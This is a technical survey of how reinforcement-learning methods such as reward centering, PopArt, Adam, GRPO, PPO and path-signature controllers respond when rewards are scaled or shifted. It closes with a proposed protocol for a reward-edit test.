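Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, subtract only the average reward from each reward. They do this because, without centering, the values in a continuing task contain a large constant that the learner has to estimate separately for every state and action. This constant is the average reward divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. In a task where the learner accepts or rejects jobs for a limited number of servers, with γ = 0.99, the learned values were about 268 without centering and 0.42 with it.

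Naik and colleagues then made five versions of the task by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to all rewards. Ordinary Q-learning learned at very different rates in the five versions, although the best policy is the same in all of them. Q-learning with centering behaved almost identically in all five. They found the same difference in Catch, a game in which the learner moves a crate to catch falling fruit.

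Each shift was present from the start of training, so the running average didn't have to move away from an old value. A shift in the middle of a run is harder to adjust to. In the two-option example, a centred learner that has settled on A has an average reward of 1.0 and estimates of 0 and −0.2. If rewards then shift by −1 and the average also moves a tenth of the way at each step, the estimate for A falls to −0.1, −0.18 and −0.243, and the learner leaves A after three choices, just as it would without centring. If the average moves halfway at each step, the estimate for A falls no lower than about −0.15, and the learner never leaves. Two learners that differ only in how fast the average moves can therefore give opposite results.

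Centering is unsuitable for tasks that end, as Naik and colleagues point out, because subtracting a constant there can change the best policy.

Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026), in *Relative Value Learning*, remove the constant in another way. Their critic never estimates the value of a single state. It estimates the difference in value between two states, and trains on the difference between the two rewards that follow them:

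Δ(sᵢ, sⱼ) ← (rᵢ − rⱼ) + γΔ(sᵢ′, sⱼ′)

A constant added to both rewards cancels immediately, with no running average to update. The policy-gradient method PPO scored higher with this critic than standard PPO did on 30 of 49 Atari games. Höftmann and colleagues did not test reward shifts, but their formulas imply two limits to the invariance. First, if only one of the two next states ends an episode, the training target contains one reward on its own, so a shift no longer cancels. Second, the actor still learns from individual rewards, so a shift adds a term to its updates that averages out to zero but makes them noisier.

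PopArt handles both scale and shift in the critic. It keeps a running mean μ and scale σ of the returns the critic is trained to predict. The network outputs a normalised value n, and the learner computes the predicted value V = σn + μ. Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt also adjusts the last layer of the network so that V stays the same. For example, if μ goes from 0 to 2 and σ from 1 to 4, an output of n = 6 becomes (6 − 2)/4 = 1, and V is still 6.

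*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested an actor-critic learner on Catch at three reward scales, with 12 runs for each. At the normal scale, the learner scored 0.993 without PopArt and 0.975 with it. With rewards 1,000 times larger, it scored 0.002 without PopArt and 0.996 with it. With rewards 1,000 times smaller, both versions scored less than 0.01, close to random play. PopArt therefore made this learner insensitive to a large increase in scale but not to a large decrease.

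How quickly the statistics update also matters. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) used PopArt with a step size of 0.001, so the running mean covers about 10% of the distance to its new value in 100 updates and 95% in about 3,000. The paper also limited the scale to between 0.001 and 1,000, so PopArt could not fully correct for an edit that pushed the scale outside that range.

### Reward clipping and Adam

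Before PopArt, learners for Atari games usually clipped their rewards, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. Doubling then has no effect on a learner whose rewards are all 1, 0 or −1. But clipping can also erase the ranking of options. In the two-option example, doubling gives 2.0 and 1.6, and clipping turns both into 1. The greedy learner stays with A because it never tries B again, but a learner that explores would come to rate the two options equally. If the experimenter instead doubles the rewards after clipping, the learner receives 2.0 and 1.6.

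*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), which introduced PopArt, gives a case where this affected play. In the game Time Pilot, the learner with PopArt learned to quickly shoot a mothership, which earns many points and leads to the next level. With clipping, a large reward like this counts the same as a small one. Most learners needed clipping, however. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent had to learn 57 Atari games, and without clipping the agents that lacked PopArt learned nothing in at least half of them.

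A learner can also be insensitive to scale because of its optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes of parameters. The widely used optimiser Adam keeps a running average m of each gradient and a running average v of its square, and takes a step of

η · m/(√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. If scaling the reward multiplies all gradients by c, it multiplies both m and √v by c, and the step stays the same as long as √v is much larger than ε. *Return-based Scaling* found that Adam seemed to neutralise many of the differences in reward scale between Atari games. Its ε was 0.001. With that setting, shrinking a steady gradient from 1 to 0.001 halves the step, and shrinking it to 0.00001 cuts the step to about 1%.

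Adam also takes time to adjust. With its usual settings, m moves 10% of the way to a new value at each update, while v moves only 0.1%. If a steady gradient grows tenfold, the step is about 4.9 times its normal size after ten updates and within 3% of normal after 3,000. Scaling up the reward in the middle of training can therefore cause a burst of large updates, even in a learner that would train equally well at either scale. Adam does not similarly correct for shifts, because a shift changes some gradients more than others.

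### Rewards compared within a group

Language models commonly learn by group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a grader gives each a reward. As Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, set out, GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the rewards in that group. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all rewards in the group are equal, every advantage is 0 and the group contributes no learning signal.

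An affine edit to the whole group changes μ to cμ + b and σ to cσ. The advantage becomes

(crᵢ + b − cμ − b)/(cσ) = (rᵢ − μ)/σ

and nothing about the update changes. Four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. With a scale of 2 and a shift of 3, their rewards are 5, 5, 3 and 3, and their advantages are the same. Unlike a running average, the group's own statistics have no memory, so the edit cancels in the very first update. GRPO is the clearest case of a learner whose policy comes from reward and which nevertheless passes an affine reward-edit test. The one exception is that implementations often add a small constant to σ, and a scale close to zero would then have an effect.

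Researchers have overlooked this cancellation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that scales each prompt's rewards differently to give some prompts more weight. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's division by σ removes the scaling, so the method has no effect.

Editing only part of a group gives a very different result. Suppose all N answers have the same reward, and the experimenter subtracts an amount d from one of them. The mean falls by d/N, and the standard deviation becomes d√(N − 1)/N. The edited answer has an advantage of

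−d(1 − 1/N) ÷ (d√(N − 1)/N) = −√(N − 1)

and d cancels. In a group of eight, the edited answer has an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others has +0.38, whether d is 0.001 or 1,000. Before the edit, all eight advantages were 0. A tiny edit to one answer has produced a full-sized update.

When the rewards already differ, editing only some of them mixes the edit with the original signal. If the experimenter adds 1 to one correct and one incorrect answer in the group of four, the rewards change from 1, 1, 0 and 0 to 1, 2, 0 and 1. The advantages are then 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0, so the unedited correct answer gets the same advantage as the edited incorrect one.

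In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) observed this effect with real graders. They had the same grader score a fixed set of answers twice and compared the resulting updates. When one answer's score changed, the advantages of all the others in the group changed too. Some pairs of scorings gave updates that pointed in partly opposite directions. The scores differed because of randomness in the grader, not deliberate edits, but GRPO processes both in the same way.

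The effect of an edit that begins partway through an episode depends on what the learner compares. Many versions of GRPO compare the total reward of each answer or run. Suppose one run earns 3 in its first half and nothing in its second, and another run of the same length earns 1 and then 4. The second run has the higher total, 5 to 3. If the experimenter scales the rewards in the second half by 0.25, the totals become 3 and 2, and the update favours the first run. This happens even if the learner did not foresee the edit, because it compares the runs after both are over.

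When two runs have the same length, a shift in the second half adds the same amount to both totals and cancels. But when the lengths differ, even a shift that covers the whole episode doesn't cancel. If a correct answer takes 10 steps and an incorrect one takes 30, a bonus of 0.1 per step changes their totals from 1 and 0 to 2 and 3, so the incorrect answer now earns more.

Other versions compare individual steps. In *SocialRL* (2026), the learner pools the rewards from every turn of every conversation and normalises them. Each turn's advantage is the discounted sum of the normalised rewards that follow. If all conversations have the same number of turns and a shift starts at the same turn in each, it adds the same amount to every advantage at a given turn, like a change of baseline. The shift makes individual updates noisier and shrinks the useful signal by increasing σ, but it does not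 favour one action over another on average.

A large pool can magnify a small edit to the reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines agents trained with GRPO on pools of individual steps, about 50 from each of four runs. In a pool of 200 steps, a single step whose reward differs from all the rest can have an advantage of √199, about 14. If the learner compared the totals of the four runs instead, the largest possible advantage would be √3, about 1.7. The paper reports measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction, caused by a small bonus for individual steps.

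### When the division by the standard deviation goes

Dividing by the standard deviation σ has drawbacks, and several newer methods leave it out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that GRPO divides by σ, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups in which σ is zero. Under Dr. GRPO, the advantage is rᵢ − μ, so adding a constant to every reward in a group still leaves the advantages unchanged, but multiplying the rewards by c multiplies every advantage by c.

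The effect of that on the policy depends on the rest of the update. If the experimenter scales every group's rewards equally, all gradients grow by the same factor, which Adam largely removes. Lin and colleagues remove it explicitly by dividing all advantages in a batch by their overall size. If the experimenter scales only some groups' rewards, those prompts gain weight relative to the others, and neither method removes the difference.

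Many training set-ups also penalize the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself (a KL penalty). *CorrGRPO* (2026) notes that scaling a group's advantages preserves the direction of that group's reward gradient, but not the direction of the full update if the penalty's strength stays fixed. Halving the rewards under Dr. GRPO therefore doubles the penalty's weight relative to the reward, and would do the same for an entropy bonus.

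DAPO's filter normally drops a group in which all answers are correct, because their rewards have zero standard deviation. If the experimenter changes the reward of only one of those answers, the standard deviation is no longer zero and the group returns to training.

An edit must also cover the whole reward, because scaling only part of it can change which answer the learner favours. *MO-GRPO* (2025) considers learners that add up several rewards, such as one for accuracy and one for style. Suppose one answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for style, and another scores 0 for accuracy and 0.8 for style. The first has the higher total, but doubling only the style reward raises the second's total to 1.6, and GRPO then favours the second. The paper normalises each reward separately before adding them, so scaling or shifting any one of them does not affect the result.

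### A constant shift that disrupted PPO

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) give the most detailed measurements of constant shifts in a modern learner in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. They used PPO to train agents to defend a simulated network of ten computers against an attacker. Every episode lasted 100 steps, so a shift could not make it worthwhile to end an episode early. The original reward was 1 for each step with no compromised computer and 0 otherwise. They compared shifts of +0.5, 0, −0.5, −1 and −1.5, and judged each agent by the number of computers the attacker compromised, which does not depend on the reward.

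At first the shifts had a large effect on performance, which Bates and colleagues traced to how the software limits gradients. PPO trains a policy together with a critic, which estimates values. To prevent sudden jumps, the implementation limits the size of their combined gradient and shrinks both parts when it is too large. A shift of b moves the values the critic has to learn by about b/(1 − γ), which is −18.75 for a shift of −1.5 at their discount factor of 0.92. The critic's estimates start near zero, so its errors and gradients are large. Shrinking the combined gradient to the limit then leaves the policy's part so small that the policy hardly learns.

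The measured value gradient was 4.3 times as large as the policy gradient without a shift, and 14.4 times as large with a shift of −1.5. If the two gradients belong to separate parameters and the limit applies to their combined length, the policy's part can be at most 23% of the limit without the shift and 7% with it.

Bates and colleagues then gave the policy and the critic separate networks and separate limits. In the version with two defensive actions and the attacker moving first, all 25 training runs found the best policy at every shift. With the defender moving first, the only failure was one run out of 25 at a shift of −1.5. Some sensitivity remained in the hardest version, which has a third action and varies the order of moves, where the attacker compromised 4.98 computers on average at a shift of −1.5, compared with 2.69 without a shift. Bates and colleagues also retuned other settings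 when they separated the limits, so the separation may not explain all of the improvement.

An experimenter comparing these agents would have found a strong response to shifts before the repair, and the response would have mostly disappeared afterwards. Both versions learned the task from the same reward, so the strength of the response measured a property of the software more than how much the agents relied on reward.

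### Rewards that change during training

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) come closer to a reward-edit test in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, because they change the reward during learning. They study groups of learners in social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each learner does better by exploiting the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators receive −1 each and two defectors receive −2 each. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator −3.

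DRIVE lets learners adjust each other's rewards. A learner that is doing well reports its reward to its neighbours, they reply with the difference from their own average, and both sides add or subtract that difference. In the simple game, this swaps the payoffs of 0 and −3, so exploiting a partner no longer benefits the learner. An older method, MATE, uses a fixed bonus, which has to be at least 1 in this game. If all payoffs double, MATE's bonus has to be at least 2, while DRIVE's adjustments double along with the payoffs.

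Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times over 4,000 epochs of ten episodes each, and changed the reward from epoch to epoch according to four schedules. The first raised the scale steadily from 1 to 5, the second let it decay to about 0.02, and the third raised it in steps from 10. The fourth made it rise and fall, almost reaching zero several times. The first three schedules had no significant effect on DRIVE's learning curves. The fourth caused brief drops in cooperation when the rewards almost vanished, but DRIVE recovered quickly. MATE did much worse in nearly all cases.

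DRIVE's stability under scaling and shifting comes partly from its underlying learning algorithm, a policy gradient that normalises returns within each epoch. Altmann and colleagues prove that this normalisation cancels any scale and shift that stay constant for the whole epoch, and they say that the same learner without DRIVE is unaffected for the same reason. Both learners learn about the game entirely from reward, so their stability doesn't show that they are independent of it.

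The experiment is much stronger evidence about scaling than about shifting. Three of the four schedules contain no shift, and the fourth adds only 0.001. Shifts can also be harder to cancel than scales. In an episode of 150 steps with a discount factor of 0.95, a shift of b adds about 20b to the return counted from the first step but only b to the return counted from the last, so the shift does not cancel exactly if the learner normalises returns from different steps together.

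The proof does not cover an edit made in the middle of an epoch. Suppose that all ten episodes in an epoch would otherwise have the same return, and the experimenter adds a positive constant to the rewards from the sixth episode on. If we consider only the returns counted from each episode's first step, the normalised return is −1 for each of the first five episodes and +1 for each of the last five, however small the constant. The update then makes the actions in the later episodes more likely and those in the earlier episodes less likely, although neither half was better. If the edit had begun with the first episode, normalisation would have cancelled it.

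## What the same edits do to learners that use path signatures

Every learner described so far takes its objective from the reward signal. A controller can instead aim for a trajectory of a particular shape, such as a curve for a robot arm to trace. Path signatures describe such shapes with numbers that the controller can compute from the states it visits, without using reward. But some designs include the reward in the path or use the signature to predict reward, and a reward edit can affect those.

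### The first two levels of a signature

Suppose a robot moves 2 metres east and then 1 metre north. The first level of the path signature is the total change in each coordinate, here S₁ = 2 for east and S₂ = 1 for north. If the robot made the same two moves in the opposite order, it would end in the same place, so the first level would be the same.

The second level depends on the order of the movements. It has one term for each ordered pair of coordinates, such as

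S₁₂ = ∫ (x₁ − x₁(0)) dx₂

This term adds up the movement north, weighting each part by how far east of its starting point the robot is then. The first robot is 2 metres east during its whole move north, so S₁₂ = 2 × 1 = 2. The second robot moves north before it moves east, so S₁₂ = 0.

| Route | S₁ | S₂ | S₁₁ | S₁₂ | S₂₁ | S₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, then north | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
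| North, then east | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Straight diagonal | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Half the difference between S₁₂ and S₂₁ is the area between the route and the straight diagonal, with a sign that shows which way the route turns. For the first route, this area is 1 square metre.

Level k of the signature has a term for every ordered list of k coordinates, and each term is an integral over k moments in time order. There are infinitely many levels, but the high ones are small. For a path of length L, the size of level k is at most Lᵏ/k!. If the length is 3, this bound is 4.5 at level 2 and about 0.016 at level 10. *From Path Signatures to Sequential Modeling* (Zhao, Li and Xu, 2026) uses the bound to justify keeping only the first few levels.

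Some changes to a path do not change its signature. *Translation and sampling (reparameterisation) invariance of signatures*, part of the documentation for the Signatory software library, explains that adding the same constant to every point has no effect, so a route that starts ten metres further west has the same signature. The speed of travel has no effect either, unless time is one of the coordinates. A detour that the robot retraces exactly also leaves the signature unchanged, because the way back cancels the way out.

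### Joining paths with Chen's identity

Chen's identity gives the signature of two paths joined end to end. If path X comes first and path Y second, the first two levels are

Sᵢ(X∗Y) = Sᵢ(X) + Sᵢ(Y)

Sᵢⱼ(X∗Y) = Sᵢⱼ(X) + Sᵢ(X)·Sⱼ(Y) + Sᵢⱼ(Y)

The first robot's eastward leg has S₁ = 2 and its northward leg has S₂ = 1. S₁₂ is zero for each leg, so the full path's S₁₂ of 2 comes entirely from the middle term, 2 × 1. Higher levels follow the same pattern, and the full rule is a tensor product, S(X∗Y) = S(X) ⊗ S(Y). A controller can therefore update the signature of its past path after each move without storing the path.

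### Signature control

Ohnishi, Akinola and colleagues (2024), in *Signatures Meet Dynamic Programming*, built a method of control on this identity. It looks for the policy π that minimises

c(E[S(σ_π)])

where σ_π is the path that the policy produces and c is a cost that depends only on the signature. To follow a target path with signature s\*, the cost can be the squared distance ‖s − s\*‖².

In place of a value function, the method uses an S-function. For a state x and an action a, this is the expected signature of the path from x onwards. Its update joins the next piece of the path to what the policy is expected to do afterwards:

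S(x, a) = E[S(next piece) ⊗ S̄(x′)]

Here x′ is the next state, and S̄ is the S-function averaged over the actions the policy might take there. The Bellman equation has the same structure, but it adds a reward to a discounted value instead of joining two paths.

The Bellman equation is a special case. Ohnishi and colleagues draw a path whose two coordinates are reward and time. The path rises from zero to the first reward, stays there for one unit of time, moves to the second reward, and so on, before returning to zero. For rewards of 1, 3 and 2 without discounting, the area under the path is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, which is the return. This area is the second-level signature term with reward first and time second, so if the cost is minus that term, minimising the cost maximises the return. In a check with ten states and five steps, the table of areas matched the ordinary value table.

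Some signature objectives have no equivalent reward function. Ohnishi and colleagues prove this with a controller that takes one step, either left to −1 or right to +1, where the cost is the absolute value of its expected displacement. Always going left or always going right costs 1, while choosing at random with equal probability costs 0, so random choice is the only best policy. Under any reward function, the expected reward of random choice would be the average of the rewards for left and right, so it could tie with them but never beat both.

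The example depends on randomness in the policy or the environment. If both are deterministic and the episode has a fixed end, a designer can compute the signature cost at the end and give it to an ordinary learner as a reward. That learner would be reward-based, even though its reward was computed from a signature.

### How well signature control follows a path

Most of the experiments used a planner with a simulation model. At each step, the planner adds the latest move to the signature of its past path. It then searches for a sequence of actions. To score a candidate sequence, it joins the past path, the planned path and the remaining part of the target, and compares the signature of the combined path with the target's signature. A second term in the cost favours plans that leave less of the target to cover. The planner carries out the first action and plans again.

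In one test, two masses joined by springs had to stay at their resting positions while a small constant force, unknown to the planner, pushed on them. With only the first level of the signature, the masses settled away from those positions. They returned when the second level was included, because some of its terms measure position error accumulated over time.

Ohnishi and colleagues also compared the planner with soft actor-critic and with standard model predictive control (MPC), which plans in a similar way but follows a series of timed waypoints. A simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, had to walk along a path shaped like a "2", and a robot arm had to trace a curve while a constant disturbance acted on its joints. The table gives the average distance from the target path in centimetres.

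| Task | Signature control | Standard MPC | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 21.3 | 102.9 | 446.2 |
| Arm, no disturbance | 0.46 | 0.61 | 3.85 |
| Arm, +30 N·m | 1.67 | 2.65 | 15.67 |
| Arm, −30 N·m | 1.26 | 5.80 | 16.02 |

In the Ant task, when every method had 880 steps, only signature control reached the goal. Standard MPC needed more time to get close, and its average error fell to 10.7 centimetres in 1,500 steps and 1.9 centimetres in 2,500.

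Soft actor-critic received a reward for being close to each waypoint on time. In the undisturbed arm task, it earned slightly more of this reward than signature control did, but its average distance from the curve was about eight times as large. The reward was a poor measure of tracking accuracy. None of these experiments involved editing a reward.

### Signatures as features for predicting or earning reward

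A learner can also pursue reward while using signatures to describe its history. Zhao and colleagues trained such a model on fixed recordings of simulated robots. It predicts the recorded action from recent states, the first two levels of their signature, and a goal number. During training, the goal number is the sum of the rewards in a window of the recording. When the model controls a robot, the user sets the goal number, which is 300 for the running robot HalfCheetah.

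When Zhao and colleagues replaced this model's signature terms with simple correlations between coordinates, its average score on six sets of recordings fell from 71.2 to 51.2. But the model still learns from the rewards which behaviour is good. If the experimenter doubles every reward in the recordings and the user still asks for a total reward of 300, the model imitates windows that used to earn 150. HalfCheetah's windows are 50 steps long, so adding 1 to every reward raises each window's total by 50, and a request for 300 selects behaviour that used to earn 250. Neither edit has any effect if it begins after training and the requested total stays at 300.

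Zhao and colleagues also tested the model with recordings that gave only the total reward at the end of each run. On one HalfCheetah dataset, it scored 42.9 with or without this delay, while CQL, a form of Q-learning for recorded data, dropped from 44.0 to 1.0. This shows that the model does not need the timing of each reward. It still depends on the totals, which an affine edit would change.

*Anticipatory Reinforcement Learning* (Bloch, 2026) proposes a learner that estimates value as a weighted sum of signature terms and fits the weights to past rewards. After an edit, the weights are out of date until the learner refits them, so temporary effects like those in Q-learning can occur. In *Solving Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Control Problems with Signatures* (2026), the control is a linear function of the signature, but the objective is an ordinary quadratic cost. *Stochastic control with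 signatures via Riccati equations on the tensor algebra* (2026) instead puts the signature of a target function into the cost. Only this last design has a signature objective, so readers cannot tell from the word "signature" in a method's name how the method will respond to a reward edit.

### When reward is not part of the path

A controller does not use the delivered reward if its path contains only positions and its cost function compares the signature of that path with a fixed target. No reward edit, including scaling or shifting, can therefore change its actions, whether the edit starts at the first step or later. The same is true of a frozen policy that observes only the state, but the signature controller is still planning or learning, so it can adapt to other changes.

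The invariance holds only if no reward enters the cost by another route, and in the Ant experiment one did. Ohnishi and colleagues added a height reward to the signature cost to keep the robot from collapsing, and multiplied it by 10 to balance the two. Below a height of 0.37, this term adds 1,000 to the cost for each unit of height the robot loses. If an experimenter scaled the reward by 0.1, the penalty would fall to 100 per unit, and the planner might let the body sink lower to improve tracking. Shifting the reward would have no effect if all plans covered the same number of steps.

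### When reward is a coordinate of the path

A designer might include the reward in the path, for example to reproduce a recorded pattern of rewards. Suppose the rewards are 1, 3 and 2 at times 0, 1 and 2, joined by straight lines. If r is the reward coordinate and t is time, then Sᵣ is the net change in reward, Sᵣₜ is the area between the reward curve and its starting level, and Sᵣᵣ is half the square of the net change.

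| Edit | Delivered rewards | Sᵣ | Sᵣₜ | Sᵣᵣ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Shift of +5 throughout | 6, 8, 7 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Shift of +5 from the third reward | 1, 3, 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 |
| Scale of 2 throughout | 2, 6, 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Scale of 2 from the third reward | 1, 3, 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Adding the same constant to every reward in the path leaves the signature unchanged, because the signature depends only on changes in each coordinate. If a shift of 5 starts at the third reward, it adds 5 to the change between the second and third rewards. Later changes in reward are the same as before, but the signature of the whole path still includes that jump.

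The jump can affect behaviour. Suppose the target has a net change of 1 and the controller has already received the three rewards with the late shift. Its path now has a net change of 6, so it would look for actions that lower the reward by 5, which an ordinary reward maximiser would not do.

Scaling reward by c along the whole path multiplies each signature term by c raised to the number of times reward appears in it. Sᵣ and Sᵣₜ contain reward once, so a scale of 2 doubles them. Sᵣᵣ contains it twice, so it grows fourfold, and terms made up only of time or position do not change. If the scaling starts partway through, the path also jumps by an amount that depends on the reward at that moment.

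Because of these unequal powers, scaling can reverse a preference even if the objective contains only signature terms. Suppose a controller maximises Sᵣₜ + Sᵣᵣ. One plan has an area of 8 and a net change of 1, so it scores 8 + 0.5 = 8.5. Another has an area of 3 and a net change of 3, so it scores 3 + 4.5 = 7.5. Scaling the reward by 2 raises the first plan's score to 16 + 2 = 18 and the second's to 6 + 18 = 24.

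A tracking objective can be even more sensitive. If the target has a net change of 2, the controller chooses a route on which the reward rises by 2 over one on which it rises by 1. Once the reward is doubled and the controller's predictions reflect this, the rises are 4 and 2, so it chooses the second route instead. A learner that seeks the largest rise would take the first route both times. A signature-based learner with reward in its path can therefore fail a scaling test that many reward maximisers pass.

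Whether a uniform shift cancels also depends on how the path starts. Signatory explains that adding a point at zero to the beginning makes the signature reflect such shifts. In the example, the added point raises Sᵣₜ from 2.5 to 4.5, and a shift of +5 then raises it to 14.5.

The path that reproduces the Bellman equation also starts from zero. If each reward lasts one unit of time, the same shift raises the area by 5 per step, from 6 to 21. As with any other return, this can change the best policy only if the controller can affect how long the episode lasts.

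### Editing the target instead of the reward

If reward is not part of the path, a controller might pass the test because it doesn't respond to anything. The experimenter therefore needs a second edit that should change the controller's behaviour. The natural choice is to edit the target signature, since it determines which path the controller tries to follow.

To make a target path α times as large, Ohnishi and colleagues multiply level 1 of its signature by α, level 2 by α², and so on. For a parabola and a circle, an optimiser that matched the rescaled signatures produced larger or smaller curves of similar shape. A controller that depends on its target should respond in the same way.

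Multiplying every term by the same number would not work. For any path, S₁₂ + S₂₁ equals S₁ × S₂. The robot's route east and then north satisfies this, with 2 + 0 = 2 × 1. If the experimenter doubles all the terms, the left side becomes 4 and the right side 8, so no path has that signature. The controller would have a target it could not reach, so its response would be hard to interpret.

A controller whose cost depends only on the signature would not respond to edits that leave the target's signature unchanged. These include moving the whole target sideways, changing its speed when time is not a coordinate, and adding a detour that returns along the same line. The planner of Ohnishi and colleagues is a partial exception, because it also uses the target's position to find the nearest point where it can rejoin the target. Changing the target's shape or size is a safer test.

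An edit in the middle of an episode needs more care, because the cost covers the path already travelled. Suppose the target is 2 metres east and then 1 metre north, and the robot has completed the eastward leg. If the experimenter replaces the northward leg with a southward one, the completed leg still fits the target and the robot should turn south. If the new target is north and then east, the completed leg no longer fits. Retraced movements cancel in the signature, so the robot could still match the new signature exactly by going back 2 metres west and starting again. To avoid this, the experimenter can keep the completed part of the target and use Chen's identity to join a new ending to it.

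A planner can respond to a new target at its next decision. A learner with an S-function also has an advantage over one with a value function, because it predicts where the path will go rather than how good it is. When the target changes, these predictions remain correct for the current policy, so the learner only has to update the cost and then the policy.

### Other learners that do without the environment's reward

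Learners that don't use path signatures can also pass a reward-edit test. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (Li, 2026) describes OHIRL, a system that never receives the environment's reward. It predicts its next observation and measures the error. A fixed formula then rates an action high if the errors shrink over the following steps and low if they persist or grow. OHIRL subtracts the rating for doing nothing, learns to predict the result, and uses that prediction as the reward for a standard learning algorithm.

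Li tested OHIRL on Cart Pole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright and the score is the number of steps before it falls. OHIRL averaged 243 steps over 30 runs. A learner that used prediction error as its reward averaged 81, and one whose reward was always zero averaged 9. In Taxi, where a cab has to pick up and deliver a passenger, OHIRL scored 7.2 and the learner with zero reward scored −772. OHIRL received a flag when an episode ended, which in Cart Pole usually means that the pole has fallen. The flag alone does not explain the result, because the learner with zero reward had the same interface, including the flag.

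Editing the environment's reward cannot affect OHIRL, but editing its internal rating can. A constant added to every rating cancels out when OHIRL subtracts the rating for doing nothing, but scaling the ratings also scales the internal reward. Li tried three other weightings of the formula that still favoured shrinking errors, and the top-ranked action stayed the same in 92% to 94% of cases. When Li reversed the formula's sign, the top-ranked action changed in every case. Li describes the claim as "absence of environment reward, not absence of internal evaluation".

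In *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference*, Hill (2025) studied a network of 30 cells that also learned Cart Pole. Active inference is a theory in which a system acts to keep its sensations predictable. Each cell adjusts its connections, and sometimes its position on a grid, to reduce the gap between its actual and expected activity. Hill compared three versions of the network. One received bursts of random activity as punishment for letting the pole fall, one also received them when the pole leaned, and one received none. All three learned about equally well.

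Learning was unstable, and a network that kept the pole up for 500 steps in one episode might fail after ten steps in the next. Hill therefore stopped all learning as soon as a network first reached 500 steps. The 100 networks that reached this point then succeeded in 82% of further episodes on average. Stopping there let the task score affect behaviour by determining which policy to keep, so the 82% reflects selection as well as learning.

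The lock could also make the network sensitive to a reward edit. Cart Pole normally gives a reward of 1 per step. If the software triggered the lock when the summed reward reached 500, doubling the reward would freeze a network after 250 successful steps, and halving it would prevent a network from locking within a 500-step episode. If the software counted steps directly, neither edit would affect when the lock triggers.

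### The closest existing comparison

No published experiment applies the same reward edits to both kinds of learner, so the contrast between them is derived from their equations. The experiments that do edit rewards used only reward-based learners. Altmann and colleagues varied the reward scale during training. In *LocusRL* (2026), reversing the sign of one reward severely damaged learning in all three training runs.

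The closest comparison is an experiment by Ohnishi and colleagues, though it did not involve editing the reward. Two learners controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that had to make a long jump. One used an S-function and a signature cost. The other, soft actor-critic, received a reward at the end of each episode, computed with the same signature formula. Over five runs each, the signature learner improved quickly and then stalled, while soft actor-critic improved slowly but steadily.

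This pair would suit a reward-edit test because the two learners have almost the same task, but only one needs a delivered reward. Doubling that reward should disturb soft actor-critic until its value estimates and temperature adjust. Adding a constant at every step could have a lasting effect, since a Hopper episode can end early. The signature learner computes its own cost, so neither edit should affect it. This needs checking first, because its implementation also includes a network for ordinary action values, and the edits could affect the learner if any delivered reward reached that network. Changing the size of the target jump should alter the behaviour of both learners, but soft actor-critic could respond only after receiving rewards computed from the new target.

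## How to run the test and measure the response

To test either Hopper learner, an experimenter would start two copies of it from the same point partway through an episode, edit the reward that one copy receives, and measure how far the two copies' behaviour diverges.

### Copying the learner

The copies must contain everything that can affect later actions. For a neural network learner, this includes its parameters, its critic, the optimiser's running averages, any running reward statistics, its stored experience and its memory. If the edit happens mid-episode, the experimenter also has to save the states of the environment and the random number generators.

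In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a similar procedure to compare candidate rewards written by language models. At a checkpoint in training, they copy the policy, critic and optimiser state, train each copy briefly under a different reward, and score all the copies on the same measure of success. When they reset the critic at a change of reward, their measure of critic instability peaked at 3.113, compared with 0.064 in their most successful runs, which kept the critic. This suggests that if an experimenter restored both copies without their critics, the edit would act on learners that were already unstable.

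Both copies also need the same amount of training. When Wu and colleagues gave their baseline the extra training steps that their own method uses to compare rewards, the baseline's average peak success score rose from 0.215 to 0.339.

The edited and unedited copies should start with the same random seeds, so that chance affects both in the same way. Their actions must then match exactly until the edit begins. A second unedited copy should match the first for the whole run. If it does not, the software or hardware is adding randomness that the seeds don't control.

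Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, caught an error with a check of this kind. Deleting rewards from a language model's input changed its log-probabilities for the first choice by up to 0.095, even though the input before that choice was the same. The difference disappeared when Xie repeated the calculation with all inputs at the same length.

### Confirming that the edit arrived

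The experimenter should record the reward at the point where the learner uses it, because an edit may not reach the learner. In *LocusRL*, some learners of the game Connect Four were meant to receive extra rewards from a stored table of a language model's judgements. In the first batch of training runs, only 34% of lookups found an entry for one type of learner, and 43% for another. The other lookups added no reward, so doubling the extra reward would have left the reward for most moves unchanged.

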